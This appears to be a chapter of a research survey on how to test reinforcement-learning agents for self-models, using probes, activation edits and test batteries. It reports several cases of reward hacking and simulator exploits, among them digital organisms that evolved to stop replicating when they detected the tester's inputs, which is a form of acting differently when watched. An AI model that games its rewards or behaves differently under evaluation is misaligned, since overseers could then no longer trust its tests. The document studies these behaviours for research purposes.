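Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The hiders earned 1 when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers' rewards were the reverse. The hiders learned to build forts, then the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and then the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. After 380 million episodes, the seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and "surfed" on it to the fort. This works because an agent can push itself along without touching the ground,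 and the box it is holding moves with it.

The hiders also found simulator faults. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they pushed ramps through the outer wall by forcing them into a corner at just the right angle.

The designers regarded climbing a ramp as a skill and surfing a box as exploiting a fault, but the agents had no basis for this distinction because they had never experienced any other physics. Exploiting a fault therefore can't by itself show that an agent knows its world is artificial. The same is true of many cases in the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Simulated creatures selected for their speed over the ground evolved to be tall and fall over. A program evolved to bring landing aircraft to a gentle stop applied forces so large that the stored number overflowed to zero, which the simulator scored as a perfect landing.

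One case in that collection comes closer to an agent knowing that it is being tested. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small self-copying programs, from evolving to replicate faster. His system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

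Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Performing certain tasks sped up replication, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time, so a fast replicator could pass the test by chance. An organism that stops replicating on a particular input has to respond differently to the test and to its normal environment. One that passes by chance doesn't, yet both seem to be hiding an ability from the tester.

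### Cases from 2026

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes policies trained in learned simulators, which are neural networks trained to imitate a robot's physics. The networks learned from 10,000 recorded moments, none of which included a fall. At most 0.2 per cent of 512 episodes in the learned simulators ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a physics simulation. Reinforcement learning had found the situations in which the learned simulators' errors favoured the policies. *The Open Ant* (2026) similarly reports behaviour that earned a high reward in simulation but that the physical robot couldn't reproduce.

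Dharna and colleagues collected several older cases that look more like knowledge of the software. In one, researchers trained agents to win small battles in the game *StarCraft II*. The rewards rose as expected, but the agents had learned to leave the "field of control", the area where the simulator carried out their commands. Outside it, the game's built-in program took over their units and fought well. The agents only had to learn that leaving the area led to higher rewards, even if they seem to have understood that another controller was available.

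Resets also shape behaviour that seems unrelated to them. Designers of simulated walkers usually end the episode when the body drops below a certain height. When one team removed this rule while searching for varied ways of moving, the humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. A walker that stays upright in ordinary training may therefore do so because of the reset, whether or not it represents the reset.

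### Two ways to read the behaviour

One possible reading of these exploits is that reward shaped a habit that fits a regularity in the environment. Lehman and colleagues describe researchers who wanted networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers had always presented food and poison alternately, so the networks evolved to ignore the objects and alternate between eating and not eating, using only their latest reward.

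On the other reading, the agent represents the episode as something that will end. It estimates when the end will come and what will follow, and it can combine these estimates with new facts. An agent that counts its steps and acts on the count is one intermediate case. It already has a small self-model by the definition used here, because the count represents its own situation.

Neither reading implies that the agent knows the run is artificial. A footballer knows a match will end without thinking the pitch is a simulation. A domain-restricted agent knows of little or nothing outside its runs, so it has little or nothing to contrast them with.

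### Tests that separate the readings

Most of these tests can use the corridor. A gate holds the avatar between the coins for a random number of steps, and key presses have no effect until the gate opens, so the agent can't keep time by moving about. The screen shows no clock. The tester trains the agent on blocks of episodes with limits of 16, 20 and 24 steps, and lets its memory carry over from one episode to the next. The tester then switches learning off and makes one change at a time.

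The tester can change the time limit without signalling it to the agent. With a limit of 20 steps, the agent can reach the large coin if the gate opens within 15 steps. If the tester cuts the limit to 12, the gate must open within 7. No agent can predict the cut in the first short episode, so the tester should look at the episodes that follow.

One test is to move the large coin from five steps away to eight. The latest useful opening under the 20-step limit is then after 12 steps. The agent can see the new distance, so this test also works for agents that forget everything between episodes.

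The tester makes the time limit unpredictable, so that the agent is equally likely to have three or ten steps left when the gate opens. The agent can give up a little reward to use a key that shows the time left, and using the key takes no time. Knowing the time left raises the average reward from 5 to 5.5, so the information is worth up to 0.5. It is worth nothing if the large coin is only two steps away. The agent must have learned beforehand what the display means.

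Suppose the avatar can slip through a wall at one corner of a room, and the tester plans to move the gap to a different corner. The tester should first replay the agent's recorded key presses with a simple script, a check similar to one that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends for simulator bugs. If the script earns the same reward from the same start, the exploit doesn't require the agent to perceive anything. Testing the agent from different starts will show whether it can adjust.

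One test changes the consequences of a reset. Once per session, the agent may abandon its board for a fresh one, which is worth 5 points on average. With no penalty for resetting, it should abandon any board worth less than 5. The tester then makes every fresh board start on a red tile, which the agent has already learned elsewhere takes away 4 points. Now it should abandon only boards worth less than 1. The test requires that training counted the reward from both boards, because an agent trained to maximise reward only up to the reset has no reason to take the fresh board into account.

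| Change | Prediction if training shaped a habit | Prediction if the agent represents the episode |
|---|---|---|
| The limit drops from 20 steps to 12 | It keeps going right after late openings | Within a few episodes it goes left after late openings but still goes right after early ones |
| The large coin moves to eight steps away | It still goes right if the gate opens after 13 to 15 steps | It goes left in those cases from the first trial |
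| Information about time is for sale | It buys always or never, or whenever the screen looks like those on which buying paid | It buys only when the answer could change its choice and the price is below 0.5 |
| The fault moves | It keeps pushing at the old corner | It tries other corners after a few failures |
| A reset leads to a penalty | It abandons as many boards as before | After one or two penalties it abandons only very poor boards |

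The fault test is the weakest evidence of self-knowledge, because an agent that looks for the gap elsewhere has flexible knowledge of walls but may know nothing about itself or its run. In hide-and-seek, the agents received the time left in the preparation phase as an input, so their good use of that phase isn't evidence that they had learned how long it lasted.

Results may also be mixed. An agent that adjusts to the moved coin but not to the shorter limit can combine its step count with a new distance, but training may have fixed the limit in its weights. A probe might also find the time left in the agent's activations, but the tester would still have to show that the agent uses it. If the agent adjusts to both the limit and the coin but ignores the tile after a reset, it may know how long its current run will last without representing the next one.

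## Looking for self-representations in a network's activations

An agent that takes the nearer coin when time is short may have an estimate of the time left or only a habit, and behavioural tests don't always show which. If the agent is a program, a tester can also use a probe to search its activations for the estimate, then edit those activations to see whether the agent uses the estimate.

### From probe to edit

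In the walled-board example, the agent gets three free moves and then a single press to take its avatar out through a gap.

1. *Choose a variable about the agent.* It could be the agent's position, its heading, the time left, its next planned move or its own recent errors. Here it is which of the four figures the agent controls. Before looking inside the network, write down what the agent should do differently if the value changed.
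2. *Record activations.* Switch off learning, run several thousand episodes, and save the activations after the third move together with the right answer.
3. *Train a linear probe.* It gives each figure a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and picks the figure with the highest score. Test it on new episodes.
4. *Run the controls.* Train the same kind of probe on an untrained network of the same design, on the raw pictures and key presses, and on activations paired with shuffled answers.
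5. *Edit the activations.* In an episode where the avatar is figure 3, raise the score for figure 1.
6. *Compare the result with the prediction.* The agent should press towards figure 1's gap, and random edits of the same size should have this effect much less often.

The probe has to be simple. The record of presses and movements nearly always contains the answer, so a powerful probe could compute it whatever the network had learned. A linear probe can't, because it adds up presses and movements without testing whether they match. If the presses are random, it should score about 25 per cent on the raw record. It may do somewhat better on an untrained network, whose random mixing of inputs may produce a few useful comparisons by chance. Only the margin over both controls is evidence of what training added.

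For the edit, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, make the smallest change that brings a score up to a chosen level. If h is the list of activations, p the probe's weights for figure 1 and α the target score, the edited activations are

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Suppose there are only two activations, h = (1, 0), and the probe's weights are p = (3, 4), so the score is 3. To raise it to 13, the tester adds 10/25 of p, which is (1.2, 1.6), and gets (2.2, 1.6). The tester chose this edit to raise the score, so only the agent's next press counts as a result.

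### "Mine or yours" in Othello

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to enclose a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the player's colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that a network trained only to add legal moves to lists of moves had formed a representation of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reached the same conclusion for seven language models.

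Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the original network represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe for black, white or empty squares was right at most 75 per cent of the time. When they relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent, compared with at most 37 per cent for an untrained network. They then edited the representation to change the owner of one disc. Judged against the altered board, the average number of errors in the network's predicted moves fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it.

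The network clearly uses the code, but "mine" means only "belonging to whoever moves next". The network predicts both players' moves and has no side of its own, so the labels "mine" and "yours" swap at each turn. The code is also convenient for reasons unrelated to a self. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for a legal move require only a distinction between the mover's discs and the opponent's.

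A network that plays one side could have an ownership code, which a tester can distinguish from a colour code or a turn code. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and s be +1 when the network plays black and −1 when it plays white. A colour code follows c, a turn code follows c × t, and an ownership code follows c × s. On the network's own turns, t always equals s, so the turn code and the ownership code are identical. The tester therefore has to record activations during the opponent's turns as well, and have the network play black in some games and white in others.

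Othello also shows why a network may not use information that a probe can read. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same kind of network on the standard game and three simpler versions. Some versions had no flipping, and some let players place a disc next to any disc of their own. In the table, a probe scores 1 if it reads the board perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing each square's most common state. An edit scores +1 if the network's predictions fit the edited board and −1 if they still fit the original.

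| Version of the game | Linear probe on the list of moves | Linear probe on the network | Edit along the probe | Edit that overwrites a layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Simpler placement, flipping | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Simpler placement, no flipping | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

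In the last version, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a disc's position determines its colour. A probe can read the colours perfectly even from an untrained network, but the trained network does not need to represent them separately from position, and editing them has no effect. Similarly, if an agent's avatar is red in every episode, a probe could find it even though the agent needs no record of which figure it controls.

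A failed edit can also mislead. In the third version, the legal moves still depend on the discs' colours, yet neither kind of edit worked. The method in the last column trains a small network to turn a description of the board into a full layer of activations, which then replaces the original layer. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted this method to a single point in the game instead of every point, its score for changing one disc rose to +0.86, which shows that the network did use the colours and the earlier edits had missed them.

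### Collisions and maps in blind navigators

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues trained agents to cross simulated houses without sight or touch. At each step, an agent received its own position and heading and the goal's coordinates. The agents reached the goal in 95 per cent of episodes in houses they had never visited, mostly by following walls.

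A probe that found the agent's position or heading would prove little, since both are in its input. Collisions are a better variable because the agent has no collision sensor. It can detect one only from having moved less than usual after trying to go forward. A linear probe on the agent's memory identified collisions with 98 per cent accuracy, and 10 of the 3,072 units were enough for 96 per cent. To test whether the agent uses these units, a tester could set them to their "collision" values while the agent is in the middle of an empty room. If it uses them, it should start turning as if it had reached a wall.

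The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of an episode. Its plans overlapped with the real ones by 32.5 per cent on average, compared with 12.5 per cent when the memory came from an untrained network that had followed the same path. They then copied the agent's memory into a second agent at the original starting point. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85, compared with 63 for the first, on a scale where 100 means always taking the shortest path. But second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 72, so the copied memory accounts for only about 13 points of the 22-point improvement.

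The second agent had learned to use such memories during its own training, so it works like an elaborate probe and doesn't show that the first agent used the floor plan. Limiting the first agent's memory gives better evidence. With no memory, the first agent almost never reached the goal, and its success kept improving until it could remember about 1,000 steps, so it evidently needs a long record of some kind.

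The floor plan in that memory models the house rather than the agent. Apart from the collision code, its closest thing to a self-model is a record of the agent's own route. Wijmans and colleagues could decode where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier, though less accurately for detours that had led nowhere. They found no convincing floor plans in agents with a depth camera, so a tester can't assume that a better-equipped agent will have the same representations.

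### Planned moves in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a separate world model. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. Both did far better than probes that received the board itself.

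Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels. Random vectors of similar length had the same effect in 28 to 34 per cent of levels, so the comparison with random edits is necessary. Edits to the planned path of a box worked in 56 to 81 per cent of levels.

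Taufeeque and colleagues got a very different result on ordinary hard levels, where the edits were meant to change single steps. Their later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), examined the same network without probes. They found that certain groups of units, which they call *path channels*, each represent movement in one direction, and they edited those units directly. In the table, an average edit targets one particular direction, while a best-case edit counts as a success if it produces any suitable alternative.

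| What the code predicts | Accuracy of the probe (F1, per cent) | Average edit with the probe | Best-case edit with the probe | Direct edit of path channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where boxes will go | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Where the agent will go | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% | 53.2% |

The direct edits show that the probe is part of the reason the agent seemed to represent its own route but hardly use it. Even 53 per cent is probably too low, because the agent's own route affects its next move only when it isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't exclude the moves when it was. They also erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points. Doing the same to the remaining channels, which were fewer, lowered it by 10.5 points, compared with 41.3 points for an equal number of path channels.

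A plan of this kind is a better candidate for a self-model than the Othello code. It concerns what this agent will do, which the theorems about world models leave open, and the agent acts on it. But the best route is a fact about the puzzle, so the probe may be detecting the solution rather than the agent's intentions. A tester can check this by training a second agent with different habits and comparing the two on levels they solve differently. If the first agent's activations predict its own moves on those levels better than they predict the second agent's moves, they contain more than the solution.

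### Agents with learned world models

Some agents learn an explicit world model, which can be used to train them in imagined episodes. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two such models, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Atari games. In *Breakout*, where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, linear probes on IRIS explained over 99.8 per cent of the variation in the paddle's position, but so did probes on the raw pixels. Probes on IRIS explained 85 per cent of the variation in the ball's horizontal position, while probes on the raw pixels did worse than guessing the average. The results are therefore evidence that training produced a representation of the ball, but almost no evidence that it produced one of the paddle, which is the avatar and so the object that matters for a self-model.

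Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probes' directions. Pushes along the paddle direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as pushes along the ball direction, which is some evidence that the model relies on the paddle's position. However, Zhang measured only how much the predictions changed, and pushes along many other directions might also change them. A more specific test would edit the activations to encode a paddle five pixels further right, then check whether the predicted paddle moves by that amount while the ball stays where it was.

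A model's record of its own mistakes is closer to self-knowledge. Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, trained a small version of DreamerV3, an agent whose world model keeps a running memory, on three simulated control tasks. A linear probe on this memory gave a score that closely followed a count of recent steps at which the model had been surprised:

C = Σ γⁱ × (1 if the model was surprised i steps ago, otherwise 0)

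With γ = 0.95, a surprise 13 steps ago counts about half as much as a current one. On a cart-and-pole task, this count explained 80 per cent of the variation in the probe's score, compared with 52 per cent for the current surprise alone. It explained 86 per cent on a second task but only 26 per cent on the third.

Aadithiyan concluded that the model uses the signal, because removing it from the memory lowered the probe's score and often changed a decision about when to check a real observation. But that decision was a threshold on the probe's score, which an edit along the probe's direction is bound to change. About half of the effect remained ten steps later, so the memory does carry the signal forward, but the model's next-step prediction error didn't clearly change in any of five separately trained copies. The data also came from random actions, so there was no trained behaviour for the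 signal to influence. Until an edit changes what the agent does, this record is closer to the self-driving car's fault log than to a self-model.

Probes can also fail to find a variable that is clearly present in the agent's observations. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) describes a Dreamer-style model that observed several slowly changing variables along with a strong distraction. A linear readout could recover about 85 per cent of the variables' variation from the observations, yet the variables could be missing from the part of the model's state under study. Dreamer-style models keep two kinds of state, so a tester should probe both before reporting that a variable is absent.

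If a probe succeeds but an edit does nothing, the tester can try copying activations from another run. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, let three world models predict a few steps ahead on three tasks, then replaced some of each model's activations with those it would have had if it had seen the real image. This improved the next eight predictions in all nine combinations of model and task. They also tried ten methods for estimating the right edit, and in eight combinations the best of these did worse than copying. For example, copying improved the overlap between DIAMOND's predicted image of a cart and pole and the real image by 9.0 points, while the best estimated edit improved it by 0.3. A tester who had tried only the estimated edits might have concluded that those activations hardly mattered.

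On the walled board, the tester can look for two episodes that end with the same picture but different avatars, and copy the agent's memory from one to the other. If the agent now presses towards the other figure's gap, its memory carries the information in some form. The memory may hold only a raw record of presses and movements, so the tester still needs the more specific edit to show that the agent stores which figure it controls.

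### The stable subnetwork in a walking robot

All these methods require the tester to choose a variable in advance. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* instead looks for whatever part of a network stays the same while the robot learns different tasks. The paper argues that this stable part should represent the robot's body, because the body stays the same across tasks.

The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then to "wiggle" (turn on the spot), then to "bob" (hop up and down), and repeated the cycle 50 times. Only the reward changed between behaviours, and each new phase started from the previous phase's network. They compared ten such runs with eight control runs in which the robot learned only to walk.

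To find the stable part, they showed successive networks the same set of robot states and recorded how each unit responded. They grouped units with similar responses, called the largest group the "self" and pooled the rest as "task" units. Then they paired each unit with its closest counterpart in the next network and measured how much the pair differed. In the ten runs with changing behaviours, the "task" units changed an average of 16.9 percentage points more than the "self" units.

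That figure compares two parts of the same networks, not the ten runs with the eight controls. In the controls, the difference between the largest group and the rest was much smaller, especially in the first layer. But their largest groups were also very small, and size alone may affect the measure. If 80 units respond in much the same way, they are easier to match with close counterparts in the next network than units with unusual responses are. A fairer comparison would use groups of equal size. The significance test also treats 916 switches between behaviours as separate observations, although they came from only ten runs.

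Two further experiments tested whether the group of "self" units matters. In the first, the researchers froze the connections leading into some of the units while the robot learned its next behaviour. Freezing "self" units gave better results than freezing the same number of "task" units, by a median of 1.6 per cent. In the second, they reset units instead, and resetting "self" units did more harm, by a median of 0.6 per cent. When they resampled the data, these differences kept their direction 93 and 91 per cent of the time. A rank-based analysis gave stronger support, at over 99 per cent. The group therefore seems slightly more useful than the rest of the network for learning a new behaviour, but this doesn't show what it represents.

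The paper's introduction states that "the only commonality to every task is the agent itself". But gravity, friction, the flat floor and the format of the robot's observations and commands also stayed the same throughout the experiment. A group of units that had learned how hard the floor pushes back, or that only converted the sensor readings into a convenient form, would be just as stable and useful as a self-model. The researchers found the same pattern in a six-legged robot and a robot arm, but each had its own network and kept the same body throughout, so these replications don't help to tell the explanations apart.

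The missing control is to change only the robot's body. The tester would make three copies of a network that has been through the full cycle and mark the units in the largest group. The tester would retrain the first copy on the same three behaviours after lengthening the robot's legs, and the second after changing gravity and the floor's friction but not the body. Both changes should lower the robot's initial walking score by the same amount, so that the two copies have equally much to relearn. The third copy would go through another cycle with only the usual changes of reward.

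| What changes | If the group represents the body | If it represents gravity and the floor | If it is general-purpose processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reward | Stays stable | Stays stable | Stays stable |
| The reward and the legs | Changes, and freezing it slows relearning | Stays mostly stable | Stays mostly stable |
| The reward, gravity and friction | Stays mostly stable | Changes, and freezing it slows relearning | Stays mostly stable |

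The published experiment corresponds to the first row, where all three explanations predict the same result. The group may contain units that fit each explanation, so the tester should check which units change in the second row and which change in the third.

Even a clear result for the body would show only that training had fitted part of the network to that body. The policy network in this study has no memory, so it can't detect during an episode that its legs have become longer. A controller with memory, trained on many bodies, allows a stronger test. The tester can train a probe to read leg length from the controller's activations after a few seconds of walking, then edit the activations so that the probe reads a longer leg. If the controller uses that value, a robot whose legs haven't changed should step as though they were longer, and its feet should land off target by a predictable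 amount.

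## Combining the tests into a battery and reaching a verdict

A robot that misplaces its feet after someone edits its stored leg length was using that value, but it may have no information about its own errors or when its run will end. To describe a system's self-knowledge as a whole, a tester has to run several tests and combine results that may disagree. Comparative psychologists, who study how the minds of species differ, have long used sets of tests called *batteries*.

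### Batteries for apes and for machines

Esther Herrmann and colleagues published the Primate Cognition Test Battery in 2007. It has 16 tasks, some about the physical world and some about dealing with others, and *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* calls it the most comprehensive battery for non-human primates. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* recounts that children of two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on the physical tasks and much better on the social ones, a pattern that a single total score would have hidden. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of apes. Either the species are closer than people expected, or the tasks are too coarse to separate them.

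*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) adapts such tasks for machines. An agent moves around a simulated arena with walls, ramps and tunnels and earns points by touching balls that stand for food. About 60 teams trained agents for the 2019 competition without seeing the 900 tests. The best scores were 88 per cent for choosing an arm of a Y-shaped maze, 31 per cent for detours around barriers, 26 per cent for food that goes out of sight and under 10 per cent for using tools.

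*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) gave 40 of the tasks to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and to 30 of the agents. The median child earned 63 per cent of the available points and the median agent 35 per cent, although the two groups did about equally well at simply reaching food. At least six children solved each task, but the average child scored below the average pass mark. Without the children's results, a reader might have assumed that any person could solve every task. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability.

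Later systems did not do well at first. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) trained Dreamer-v3 on one version of every task, and it would still have placed only 25th out of 64. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested three language models in the arena and found that children did better at every level. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared mice with artificial agents in an arena with a predator. The language-model agent described its movements as cautious but then often behaved recklessly.

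By 2026 the best models had caught up with animals on some tests. Bugaud (2026), in *CheeseBench*, turned nine rodent experiments into grid worlds drawn in text characters. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 78.9 per cent for rodents. The comparison is loose, because the rodent figure comes from published learning curves in real mazes, and the model's figure counts only the best of three ways of drawing each maze. The scores on individual tasks are more informative. Claude solved every trial of a maze that requires remembering which arms one has visited, while no open-weight model solved more than 10 per cent. But most of the leading models scored only 10 to 40 per cent on avoiding a shock after a warning. A simple reinforcement-learning program scored 100 per cent on that task and zero on every maze, so it averaged less than an agent moving at random.

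Other batteries draw on human psychology. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) turns 25 psychological tasks into environments where an agent can act. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) gave 30 tasks to 97 people and three AI models, and measured both their answers and how they reached them.

A tester can borrow methods from Animal-AI and *CheeseBench*, though neither was designed to test for a self-model. Animal-AI has a level called "Internal Modelling", in which the lights go out at intervals. But a hand-written program that heads for food it can see was competitive with the best agents on that level, so a good score there doesn't require an internal model.

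### Adapting an animal test

The agent first needs senses and actions that make the task possible. The language models in the arena wrote short scripts such as "turn 180 degrees" and received one picture after each script, so they could spin past the food without seeing it. Bugaud found that one model's success ranged from 20 to 57 per cent depending on settings such as how many past observations it received. A translated test can also give away the answer. Rats in a water maze have to remember where a hidden platform is, but in the text version a symbol marks the platform, and a path-finding program reached it every time. Running a simple program like this on each test is an easy way to find such leaks.

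Next, the agent has to learn the interface without learning the answer. The children watched a two-minute video and practised in an arena that contained the same objects but none of the tests. What the agent should be allowed to practise depends on what is being tested. In one experiment, Voudouris and colleagues started agents right in front of a button that released food, then moved the starting point back in stages. That training is fair if the test is whether an agent can find the button, but it gives away the answer if the test is whether the agent can discover what the button does. For the self-finding test, the agent can practise with a ring around its avatar, which teaches it the keys and the walls without teaching it how to identify the avatar.

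The tester should then hold back whole types of test from training, not just new layouts. Animal researchers often count only a subject's first encounter with a new apparatus, as Crosby and colleagues note. Their 900 tests are now public, so a new agent may have trained on them. If the agent fails a type that the tester held back, training a second copy on that type shows whether the network could have learned it.

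Every test also needs a control task that requires the same seeing, moving and remembering but no self-model. For the body test, the agent could go through the same narrow passage with its usual body.

Finally, the tester varies details that shouldn't matter. The competition agents did much worse at reaching food when the walls, floor and ceiling changed colour, which suggests they relied on a shortcut. In the self-finding test, the tester can recolour all the figures alike or rotate the board.

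### What a failure can hide

Psychologists distinguish *competence*, what a system knows, from *performance*, what it does. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines neglect this distinction. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Poor hand control had hidden what they knew. Sometimes a fairer test confirms the failure. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one sign language, but it still didn't learn the grammar.

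Firestone criticised the Animal-AI competition because differences in success are hard to interpret without considering such constraints. On the competition's tasks about support and gravity, for example, even the better agents scored lower on average than a simple hand-coded program. The organisers watched the recordings and found that many agents didn't recognise food in the top half of the picture, probably because they had trained mostly with food on the ground. Someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that the agents didn't understand how things fall.

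One of Firestone's remedies is to give people the same limits as the machine. A tester can ask people to play the self-finding game with the same small pictures and four keys, and if they fail too, the game is probably too hard to read. The opposite mistake, crediting a subject with an ability it lacks, is also common. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, recall Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from its owner.

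With enough control tasks, a tester can work out which ability an agent lacks. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, do this with a *measurement layout*, a model of how a task's demands and an agent's abilities together produce success. Their layout for simple food-finding tasks is roughly

P(success) = σ(navigation ability − distance) × σ(visual ability − smallness of the food)

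where σ turns any number into a probability. The two terms multiply because good eyesight can't make up for an inability to move. The full version also allows for noise and for a preference for one side. A program then searches for the abilities that best explain an agent's successes and failures.

To check the method, one team invented 30 agents with known abilities, and another team tried to infer those abilities from the results. The second team described about 75 per cent of the agents correctly and was especially good at finding a single weakness. It missed the "fraudsters", which imitated an understanding of hidden objects with rules such as "go where the food was last seen". Another agent understood hidden objects only when they were under cups. The team concluded that this agent lacked the ability, because the layout had no variable for the type of task and a team can infer only the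 explanations that its layout includes.

### How evidence adds up

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an agent has a certain kind of self-knowledge, and that the test passes 60 per cent of agents that have it and 20 per cent of those that don't. Of 100 such agents, 30 have the knowledge and 18 of them pass, while 70 lack it and 14 of those pass. A pass therefore raises the probability to 18/32, or about 56 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 12/68, or about 18 per cent.

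If a second test has the same rates and errs for unrelated reasons, two passes raise the probability to 79 per cent and two failures lower it to 10. A second test adds less when it shares the first one's weaknesses. Suppose both tests run in a program that always draws the avatar on top, and agents without the knowledge pass by exploiting this. Of the 14 such agents that passed the first test, perhaps 80 per cent also pass the second, as do 90 per cent of the 18 agents with the knowledge. Two passes then give a probability of only 59 per cent, so the second test adds 3 points instead of 23. A behavioural test and an edit of the agent's activations are a better pair than two behavioural tests in the same program, because they are less likely to err for the same reason.

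The tester should measure the detection and false-pass rates rather than guess them. As in Burden's blind trial, a tester can build reference agents, some with the knowledge and some with every shortcut the tester can think of, and count how many of each kind pass. This requires many agents. If 59 agents with the knowledge all pass, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the test detects at least 95 per cent of agents like these.

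### A worked case: the warehouse agent

This case and its results are invented. An agent drives one of four identical carts around a simulated warehouse and earns a point for each parcel it delivers. It sees the floor from above and receives its own last key press, and its memory lasts for one shift of 60 moves. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, without language. They changed which cart it drove from shift to shift, but its cart always pulled a trailer one cell long that doesn't appear in the overhead view.

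The tester switches learning off. In trials on reference agents, 90 per cent of those with the knowledge in question passed each test, as did 5 per cent of those without it.

*What it causes.* Conveyor belts sometimes push the cart by one cell, as in the gust test. The agent makes a correcting press after 91 per cent of these pushes, but after only 7 per cent of identical movements it made itself. It also corrects pushes that cancel its own step and leave the cart where it was.

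To test whether the agent can tell which cart it is, the tester repeats the walled-board test with carts and shutters. The agent presses towards the correct gap 98 per cent of the time when its cart has a ring around it, and 94 per cent when it doesn't. An agent that picks the wrong cart always presses the wrong way, so without the ring it must have picked the correct cart in about 0.94/0.98, or 96 per cent, of trials. In the yoked replay it has no consistent preference. When the tester edits the agent's activations to indicate another cart, it presses towards that cart's gap 83 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent after random edits of the same size.

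*What its body is like.* The tester fits the agent with a trailer two cells long and lets it drive a familiar route until it stops hitting the shelves. In an aisle the agent has never practised, the trailer hits a shelf on 88 per cent of first attempts, compared with 3 per cent for the usual trailer. A copy trained with trailers of many lengths hits a shelf on 6 per cent of first attempts with the two-cell trailer.

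*What it knows or can do.* In the opt-out test, each parcel briefly shows its destination, and some labels are hard to read. The agent can deliver the parcel or hand it to a sorting machine for 0.6 points, and it hands over most of the hard ones. But it is about as accurate when it has to deliver as when it chooses to, with 91 and 90 per cent correct on easy parcels and 55 and 56 per cent on hard ones. When the reward for handing over a parcel drops to 0.5, a value it never saw in training, it immediately starts delivering hard parcels. It seems to know how well it does on each type of parcel, but not whether it remembers the destination of the one it is carrying.

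*What process it is running in.* Late in a shift, the agent has time to reach a nearby parcel but not a more valuable distant one. It heads for the distant one 64 per cent of the time, and 61 per cent of the time when the screen shows a countdown, which it has learned to use in other tasks. The choice therefore doesn't seem to come from ignorance of the time limit. The recordings show that the near parcel was behind a doorway that other carts often blocked, so the tester has to move the parcel and repeat the test.

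The probabilities before testing depend on the training, so they are higher for the cart, which changed every shift, than for the trailer, which never changed.

| Kind of self-knowledge | Probability before and after | Wording for the report |
|---|---|---|
| What it causes | 60%, then 96% | "The agent distinguishes its own movements from pushes that look the same." |
| Which thing it is | 60%, then 96% | "The agent works out which cart it drives from the effects of its key presses, and it uses a stored record of the answer." |
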